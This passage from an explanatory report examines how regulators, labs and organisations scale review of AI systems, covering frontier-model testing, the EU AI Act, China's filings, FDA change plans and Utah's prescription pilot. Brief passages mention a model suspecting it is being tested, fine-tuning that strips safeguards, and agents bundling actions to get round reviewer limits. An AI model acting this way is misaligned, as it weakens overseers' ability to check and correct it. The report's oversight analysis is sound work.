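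*Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024) reports interviews about reviews inside companies and health systems. One health interviewee said approval could take more than a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. Two others, one in health and one in finance, said they wanted to start counting the mistakes their reviews caught. If an organisation counts completed reviews but not the faults they find, Edelman's pattern could develop there unnoticed.

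Review procedures at financial firms may discourage reviewers from asking for changes. *Towards Self-Regulating AI* (2020) describes firms where committees review a final, locked version of a model. If a committee recommends a significant change, the developers produce a new version and the review starts again. A reviewer who finds a moderate fault in the last week may well decide that fixing it isn't worth another review.

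Duke's review is a counterexample, since it led to real changes in the software. Duke had stronger reasons to look for faults than an employer with a vague duty to avoid bias, because a leak of patient records would harm Duke itself. Organisations are probably more likely to do superficial reviews when the harm falls on someone outside the organisation, such as a rejected job applicant.

### Testing the most capable models

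Only a few developers make the most capable general models, so there are few reviews. But each review takes far more than 40 hours, because testers have to look for abilities that the developer may not know about. The UK's AI Security Institute said in December 2025 that it had tested more than 30 models in two years.

Releases can come much closer together than that average suggests. In November 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each released a major model within 12 days. If a thorough test takes one team four weeks, that team can test 13 models a year, almost enough for 15. But unless some developers wait or the testers do less, testing three models released in the same fortnight takes three teams, two of which might have little to do the next month.

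Testers appear to have done less in 2025. In April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days, while someone who tested GPT-4 two years earlier recalled having six months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. The independent evaluator METR said it might have underestimated what OpenAI's o3 could do, because it had tested the model for a relatively short time and with only simple software around it.

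Better access can make up for some of the lost time. When METR tested GPT-5 later that year, OpenAI let METR read some of the model's private reasoning and answered specific questions about how the model was made. A tester who reads the reasoning can learn in minutes that a model suspects it is being tested, which might otherwise take weeks of experiments. But OpenAI provided this access voluntarily, and an evaluator who insisted on more time might have lost it.

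### arXiv limits submissions

arXiv, the website where scientists post papers before journals review them, has tried to reduce the load instead. Volunteer moderators check that each submission meets basic standards. The site received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The latter produced almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers.

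Since 1 October, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month and three under consideration at once. Gault (2026) reports that Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blamed a small proportion of authors for taking up too much of the moderators' time with weak papers, which could delay good ones for days or weeks. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

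Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month's rise is weak evidence that the cap failed. Submissions had been growing by an average of 2.8% a month for two years, so about 41,500 would have been normal for October without a cap. The actual figure was only 1.5% higher, which is well within the usual monthly variation, and October has one more day than September.

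Even a cap that works as intended could reduce the total only slightly. If a tenth of all papers were the third or later that month from the same person, the cap could remove at most that tenth, and growth at the earlier rate would replace it in under four months. This is Naito's point that a one-off cut in load only postpones overload. The cap also applies only to whoever submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large groups to get round it by taking turns submitting. An AI vendor facing a similar limit could submit products through its subsidiaries.

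The total isn't the best measure of success either. If the cap stopped 3,000 weak papers while 4,000 good ones arrived from new authors, moderators might be better off despite the record. arXiv could learn more by tracking how long acceptable papers wait, how many papers it rejects, and how many submitters reach the limit. The cap's effect would still be hard to isolate, because arXiv has tightened several other rules in the past year. In January it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, and in May it announced one-year bans for submitting AI-generated junk.

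Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's submission limit ties the pace of science to how much time its volunteers have, and points out that rejected papers count towards the limit. A scientist whose AI tools produce three good results in October has to hold one back. An agency that capped the number of AI tools per vendor would create the same kind of problem for a vendor with three good products. That may be acceptable for a few months, but under a permanent cap, a shortage of reviewers would keep limiting useful work.

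### AI tools for reviewers

If reviewers used AI as effectively as applicants do, the cap might not be necessary. The FDA introduced an AI assistant called Elsa for its staff in June 2025. One official said an earlier trial had cut some review tasks from three days to minutes. The next month, FDA employees told CNN that Elsa sometimes invented studies. Neither account gives the error rate needed to work out how much of the saving remains after someone checks the output.

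*Development and validation of an artificial intelligence proof-of-concept tool* reports that a tool for South Africa's medicines regulator takes 1.5 hours to read an application for a generic drug and point reviewers to the riskiest parts, compared with an estimated 16 hours by hand. The tool handled only about 92% of applications. If staff did the rest by hand, the average would be about 2.7 hours, a time saving of 83% rather than 91%. The tool only prepares an application for review, so if the full review takes another 60 hours, the total time falls by less than a fifth.

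*Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* found that drug companies also reported time savings, of 40% to 97% in regulatory writing, but no one had independently replicated these figures. If AI helps companies write applications more than it helps officials read them, the queue will grow even though both sides work faster.

The US Energy Department's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has built AI tools for environmental review that search old documents and sort public comments. In a 2024 test, its researchers asked language models questions about impact statements. The models answered more accurately when software first found the relevant passages than when they received the whole document, and they did better on yes-or-no questions than on open-ended ones. Current models are much stronger, so these scores are out of date. The test measured only how well models understood a statement, while a reviewer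 must also notice what it leaves out.

Judgment may be harder to automate than finding errors. *Generative AI in peer review process for occupational health* compared AI tools with eight human reviewers of scientific manuscripts. Expert graders scored the AI's feedback at 3.44 out of 5 and the humans' at 2.33, and rated the AI better at identifying errors. But the humans were better at making recommendations, scoring 3.36 to the AI's 2.85.

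Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested a different kind of judgment in *TASTE*, published by Anthropic in August. They gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With only 92 pairs, even 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing, so the rerun doesn't show that models have got worse. The gap between the best model and humans is too large to put down to the small number of pairs.

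That is a reason not to let AI decide which safety projects to fund, but it is weak evidence about whether AI can review a benefits tool. Choosing between research proposals means predicting which idea will be useful, and experts often disagree. An AI reviewer of the benefits tool could run it on thousands of old claims and compare the rankings with the final decisions. The reviewer might still fail to check whether rural records were complete, so an agency should first test it on deliberately planted faults.

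## Class-based and continuing review of AI

Stanford saved work by testing ChatEHR's common tasks and sampling the rest. Legislators and regulators have also tried several ways to reduce the work of reviewing whole groups of systems. The European Union's AI Act first ranks systems by risk.

### The EU's high-risk list

The Act's high-risk tier has two parts. The first covers AI in products such as medical devices, when a fault could endanger people and the law on that product already requires outside certification. The second covers uses that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and courts and elections. A system outside both parts needs no conformity assessment, no matter how many companies adopt it.

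The list includes systems that evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits. The European Commission's *Article 6* exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk because it does one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions, or prepares for someone else's assessment. If a European agency bought the benefits tool, its vendor might argue that the tool only ranks claims, which could count as preparation. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, for instance by automatically evaluating their health or finances. The benefits tool uses personal records to predict whose claim will succeed, so it would probably stay in the high-risk tier.

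The vendor is the first to classify its system, because classification depends on the purpose the vendor states, as the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explains. A vendor that claims an exemption must write down its reasons before launch, show them to the authorities on request and enter the system in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) shortened that entry but kept the duty to register, so regulators will have a list of exempted systems to check.

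The European Commission was supposed to publish guidance with practical examples by February 2026, but issued a draft on 19 May. The guidance isn't strictly binding, but Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, expect it to influence regulators. In one example, the Commission refuses the exemption to a job-matching system because its recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see. That reading would make it hard to defend the US Office of Personnel Management's view that AI which evaluates applicants is generally not high-impact.

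### Who checks a high-risk system

Providers will assess their own systems in seven of the eight listed areas, under the European Commission's *Article 43*. Providers of biometric systems, the eighth area, may do so only if they have fully applied official technical standards. Otherwise they must hire an outside certifier, who examines the technical documentation and the company's procedures for designing and testing AI, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII*. AI in products goes through the assessment procedure for the product.

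Self-assessment makes review capacity grow with the number of vendors, much as ICLR's rule requiring authors to supply reviewers did. Its weakness is that the reviewer works for a company that wants to sell the product. National authorities can inspect the files later, and the Commission can extend outside certification to more areas, but it must first consider whether certifiers have enough capacity. A shortage like the one in medical devices could keep self-assessment in place even if it worked badly.

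There are no results yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards and many national authorities weren't ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. Certifiers that already work under product laws must apply for a separate AI designation by 28 January 2028, about six months before the product duties begin.

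The transition rules also reward vendors for leaving old systems unchanged. If a vendor sells one copy of an applicant-ranking system before the duties start, it can generally keep selling that model afterwards without a conformity assessment. A significant change to the design ends this exemption. A vendor that redesigns its system to treat older applicants more fairly could therefore face a full assessment that a competitor with an unchanged system would avoid.

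### Reviewing the model once

The AI Act also puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a developer must document how it trained and tested the model and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. The developer prepares this information once, even if fifty products use the model.

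The amount of computation used to train a model largely determines whether the EU's AI Act covers it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives an indicative threshold of 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) for models that can generate text, speech, images or video. Above 10²⁵, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic" risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including with deliberate attacks), report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, but models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

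A test of the model can't show how well it will work in a particular office. Suppose the developer reports that the model finds the correct date in 98% of typed medical records and 80% of handwritten ones. In an office where 30% of records are handwritten, it will get 7.4% of dates wrong, almost four times the error rate for typed records. The developer can measure both accuracies, but only the office knows its mix of records, whether a caseworker checks the dates, and what happens to a claimant when one is wrong.

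Companies can also change the model after its developer has tested it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on the duties of a model provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model at the 10²⁵ threshold, a company could use about 33 times the compute that normally marks a general-purpose model without taking on those duties. Compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, for less than 20 cents, removed many of its safeguards.

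The high limit spares thousands of small companies from documenting models they barely altered. It would do little harm if someone tested each finished product, and a high-risk product built on one of these models will still need its own assessment. But the product's reviewer may see the developer's long documentation and assume that someone has already assessed the changes.

### China's two routes

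China has a shorter procedure for products that use an approved model. A company offering generative AI to the public must file the service with the internet regulator if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. According to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a company needs this full filing if it develops a model, fine-tunes one or runs its own copy. If its product only calls a model that has already completed filing, the company can register the product with a local office instead.

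Since the same model can support many products, registrations might be expected to outnumber filings by a wide margin. They don't:

| Total by the end of | Full filings | Lighter registrations |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |

MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the 2025 figures and the year's additions. The 2024 totals are the 2025 figures minus those additions. AppInChina, a firm that helps foreign companies enter the Chinese market, reports the June figures.

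Full filings have also sped up this year. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records 48 in January and February, and Digital Policy Alert counts 72 in March and April. The June total implies another 120 in May and June. New registrations rose more slowly over the same periods, from 46 to 49 to about 68.

The lighter route has therefore handled only 38% of the services on the two lists. One likely reason is that China's best models are open-weight, so companies can easily run their own copies, which puts them on the full route. Another possible reason is that some developers of small products haven't registered. The lists don't show which reason matters more, and they don't record faults.

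The full review also focuses on banned political content. A 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, had developers ask a model at least 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90%, with much of the testing aimed at such content. A product built on a model that passed this test could still give people bad advice about their pensions.

### Changes approved in advance

A predetermined change control plan reduces repeated work across versions of one product, much as upstream review does across different products. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a medical device together with a plan for changing it. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will build and test each one, and what could go wrong. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without a new application.

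The FDA gave an example in a 2019 discussion paper, before the law existed. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software to reduce false alarms, provided that it still catches as many real emergencies. Later the manufacturer finds that the software can predict instability 15 minutes ahead and wants to advertise this. The plan doesn't cover prediction, so the FDA must review the change.

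If plans covered three of every four changes to the 400 systems in the earlier example, reviewers would save 12,000 of the 16,000 hours that repeat reviews take each year. They would need some of that time for longer first reviews, because a plan's safety depends on the tests it requires.

A weak update can also pass a good test by luck, particularly if the manufacturer keeps trying. Suppose the plan requires software that detects bleeding on brain scans to find at least 190 of 200 known bleeds. A version with a true detection rate of 93% has about a 17% chance of passing. If the manufacturer tries five such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 60%. Reusing the same scans lowers that figure, because the versions tend to pass or fail together, but it can also let developers learn the test's peculiarities. The plan should therefore limit the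 number of attempts and require new scans for each one.

Congress also requires a rival that uses the device as its predicate for 510(k) clearance to compare its product with the version the FDA originally reviewed, before any changes under the plan. This stops a series of small losses from lowering the standard for the next company, but it doesn't protect a hospital whose other software depends on the old version's scores, as in CERRE's example of the ward alarm.

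No published study seems to have compared recall rates for devices with and without these plans. Such a study would need to compare devices of the same type, because manufacturers may write plans mainly for software they update often.

### Utah's first 500 patients

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) describes how supervision decreases as the system gains experience:

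| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a sample every week |

Acne is a sensible place to try this design because the system can choose only from a short list of creams and similar treatments, so most mistakes should be minor. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medicines, but a renewal starts from a doctor's earlier decision.

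If 1% of the system's decisions contain a serious fault, the physician should see about one in the first 100 cases and four in the next 400. The first 100 have a 37% chance of containing none, so a first stage without one is weak evidence that the system is safe. If all 500 cases were free of faults, the true rate would probably be below 0.6%.

These figures assume that the physician notices every fault. If the physician overlooks 30% of them, as radiologists did with rare cancers in daily screening, a 95% chance of catching one requires checking 427 cases rather than 299. The physician's attention may also fade after a few hundred correct prescriptions. The state could test for this by planting faults.

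The larger problem is that the 500 cases are evidence about only one version of the system. If Nolla replaces the underlying model in the second year, the untested replacement would be checked with a weekly sample designed for a proven system. A rule that returned the system to the first stage after a major change would fix this, and reviewing the 100 cases would take about 17 hours at ten minutes each. The pilot is only about two months old, so there is little evidence yet on whether 100 and 500 cases were good points at which to reduce supervision.

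### What a sample can find

If a share *p* of cases contain a fault and a reviewer checks *n* of them at random, the chance of seeing at least one fault is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 300, this is 95%. Finding rarer faults takes far more work:

| Share of cases with a fault | Cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Hours at ten minutes per case |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 10 |
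| 1% | 299 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 499 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 4,993 |

The number of cases reviewers need to check hardly depends on how many the system handles. A sample of 300 works about as well for a system with a million users as for one with ten thousand, which is why sampling suits popular products. But the system can keep making errors while reviewers work through the sample. If a system issues 1,000 prescriptions a week and a physician checks 20 of them, it takes 15 weeks to check 300. By then the system has issued 15,000 prescriptions, about 150 of them faulty if the error rate is 1%.

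Sampling doesn't save much when there are many systems with few users. Checking 300 cases per system takes 50 hours, more than the 40-hour review it might replace, and 800 systems would need 40,000 hours. If 40 systems share a model, reviewers could take 300 cases from the whole group and have the same 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of cases in every system. If the fault affected 1% of cases in only one system, the chance would fall to about 7%.

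Reviewers can find a fault with far fewer cases if they know where to look. Suppose an acne treatment is unsafe during pregnancy, 2% of patients are pregnant, and the system wrongly prescribes the treatment to half of those pregnant patients. The overall fault rate is 1%, so reviewers would need about 300 random cases for a 95% chance of finding the problem. Five cases chosen from pregnant patients would give a 97% chance. Reviewers still need random samples to find faults that nobody has thought of.

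### Who notices failures

Sampling and monitoring help only if organisations do them. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 public reports of AI incidents since 2020. Organisations' own monitoring had detected only 24 of the incidents, and journalists, users, researchers, regulators or courts had exposed the rest. In 77.1% of the incidents, the reports contained no evidence of the kind of monitoring that the EU AI Act will require for high-risk systems.

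The 77.1% figure doesn't mean that share of organisations broke the law, since those duties haven't started. It also can't show how often monitoring works, because a company that quietly finds and fixes a fault may never appear in a public database. Mumtaz and colleagues used software to search the reports for signs of monitoring, so they may have missed monitoring that a news story didn't mention.

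They also found that 87.5% of the internally detected incidents met the Act's monitoring standard at least partly, compared with 5.3% of the others. Part of this gap comes from the coding rule for monitoring, which took into account how an incident was detected, so internally detected incidents were likely to score well by definition. The gap is therefore weaker evidence for internal monitoring than it appears. The safest conclusion is that outsiders expose most of the AI failures that become public, so a design that relies on the developer's own monitoring also needs a way for users to report problems.

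### Examining the developer

A regulator could examine how a company works instead of reviewing each system it makes. Dean Ball, who objected to Colorado's impact assessments, proposed this with Ketan Ramakrishnan in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would exempt small companies and regulate those that spend very large sums on AI research, rather than regulating models above a compute threshold. The regulator could look at a company's security, internal testing and use of unreleased models.

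In 2017 the FDA chose nine companies, including Apple and Roche, for a pilot of this approach. It wanted to see whether it could review software makers' quality practices and then ask for less evidence about each product. It ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that it would need new legal powers. Its refusal of Harrison.ai's petition in 2026 gives another reason for caution, since companies with cleared devices had kept submitting inadequate tests for new ones.

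Europe and California already rely partly on developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they will manage severe risks. In California, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic's the highest at 34% and Cohere's the lowest at 8%. Seven frameworks got no credit for internal audits.

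Stelling and colleagues judged what companies had promised in writing, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. They also built their criteria on a model framework that their own organisation, SaferAI, helped develop. Still, vague promises are a problem for this kind of regulation, because a company that promises only to "consider" a pause can hardly break that promise. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could write much better documents.

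Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a stricter plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Outside evaluators would work inside the leading labs, and labs would have to assess risks and accept outside testing. The government could block dangerous training. A lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The plan combines supervision of the company with checks on particular models.

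Evaluators inside a lab could see problems that a pre-release test would miss, such as staff ignoring a warning during training. The number of evaluators would also depend on how many labs there are rather than how many models. Ten evaluators at each of five labs would have about 80,000 hours a year in total. That would be 8,000 hours per model if the labs trained ten important models, but 800 if they trained 100. Faster development would still overload the evaluators, but much later than a team that reviewed every product.

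David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase usually means that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Large labs can more easily pay for evaluators and lawyers and wait 90 days than a new competitor can, and Anthropic would be helping to write rules that its rivals must follow. Limiting the rules to companies with very large research budgets would answer much of this objection. But it wouldn't help a company that had just grown past the limit, and the firms already above it would have the most influence over later changes.

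Evaluators can also be captured by coming to see things as the company does. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, interviewed staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York about its supervision before the financial crisis. Many described examiners as too deferential to the banks they supervised. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants but limits how long they can stay at one site. AI evaluators could similarly rotate between labs, though each would need time to learn how the next lab works.

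Developer-level regulation suits risks that arise at the developer, such as someone stealing a model or the developer hiding a test result. It leaves most questions about particular uses to others.

### A maximum load for people who supervise agents

An agent creates review work after launch because someone may have to approve its actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, proposes a maximum load for each reviewer. An organisation would decide how many actions at each level of risk a person can properly check in a given period. If requests exceeded that number, the organisation would have to slow the agents down, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers.

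Suppose five reviewers spend five minutes on each action and can each check 84 a day, or 420 in total. If 200 agents each make three requests a day, the reviewers receive 600. The organisation could pause 60 low-priority agents, which would reduce requests to 420. Or it could let software approve low-risk actions that are easy to undo, as Reid and colleagues also suggest. If these made up 40% of requests, people would have to check only 360.

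This protects the time spent on each check, as Naito's cap on reviewers' hours does, and makes the shortage obvious, because a manager whose agent has stopped will complain, whereas nobody may notice a reviewer who starts approving everything. The complaint also puts pressure on the organisation to raise the limit or call every agent important. Agents could get round the limit by bundling ten actions into one request. Pausing an agent halfway through a task can also do harm, for example if it has cancelled a patient's old appointment but not booked the new one.

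Reid and colleagues would check the limit by planting faults and recording how many of them reviewers catch, how long reviewers spend on each request, and how often they overrule the agent. If reviewers catch a smaller share of the faults when they handle more than 60 actions a day, 84 is too many. The design is sensible, but no organisation has published results showing that such a limit reduces harm.

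The limit depends on sorting agents by risk, which is difficult. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores agents from 1 to 3 on twelve aspects, such as whether their actions can be undone and how sensitive their data are. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest tier. Averaging the scores would hide a serious risk, since an agent with eleven 1s and one 3 would average only 1.17 even if the 3 meant it could make irreversible payments.

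The cautious rule may put too many agents in the top tier. If an agent had a 10% chance of scoring 3 on each aspect, independently, 72% of agents would be in that tier. The real share would probably be lower because risky features tend to occur together. But long-term memory alone scores a 3, so an assistant that remembers a user's preferred font could be placed in the same tier as one that transfers money. Liu and colleagues illustrate the scheme with an example but don't test whether agents in the top tier cause more harm.

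Reviewing agents one at a time can also miss faults that arise from their interactions. Reid and colleagues recommend testing the agents together, starting with a few in a closed environment and gradually adding more. They also raise the possibility of assessing a general-purpose agent like an apprentice, giving it more freedom as evidence accumulates. Utah's pilot does something similar for a very narrow job. An agent that can do thousands of tasks would need a track record for each important kind of task, because 500 good summaries are poor evidence that it can safely issue a refund.

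### The designs compared

The hours below assume that a full review takes 40 hours, 15 of them on the particular use, and that checking a case takes ten minutes. These figures are illustrative, not measured.

| Design | Hours per added system | Who draws the boundary | What triggers full review | How reviewers could catch a shared error | Evidence on results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers (EU) | About 1 outside the top tier, 40 inside | Legislators, then the vendor | A high-risk use with no exemption | Comparing vendors' files after launch | None yet |
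| Upstream review (EU, China) | About 15 | The regulator | A new or heavily modified model; in China, also running a copy | Testing the shared model | Counts of filings, but not of faults |
| Pre-approved change (FDA) | At least 40 at first, then the maker's own tests | The maker, with FDA approval | A change outside the plan | Comparing recalls and complaints | No comparison of recall rates |
| Tapering review (Utah) | About 83 for 500 cases, then weekly samples | The state and the company | Ideally, a serious fault or a new model | Pooling samples from similar systems | Sound arithmetic, but a very new pilot |
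| Developer-level regulation | Almost none | Legislators, by size of company | A much stronger model, in Amodei's plan | Evaluators who see all of a lab's models | Scores for written promises; mixed experience in other industries |
| Load limits for agents | Minutes per risky action | The organisation using the agents | A risky or unusual action | Planted faults and tests of the whole group | None |

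In several of these designs, the organisation under review helps decide how much review it gets. A regulator can check those decisions by reviewing a sample. Once the EU database is running, an authority could pick 59 of the systems that vendors have exempted at random and review each one fully. If vendors had wrongly exempted one in twenty, the authority would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the errors. The work would take 2,360 hours, about a year and a half for one reviewer, whether the database held 1,000 exempted systems or 100,000.
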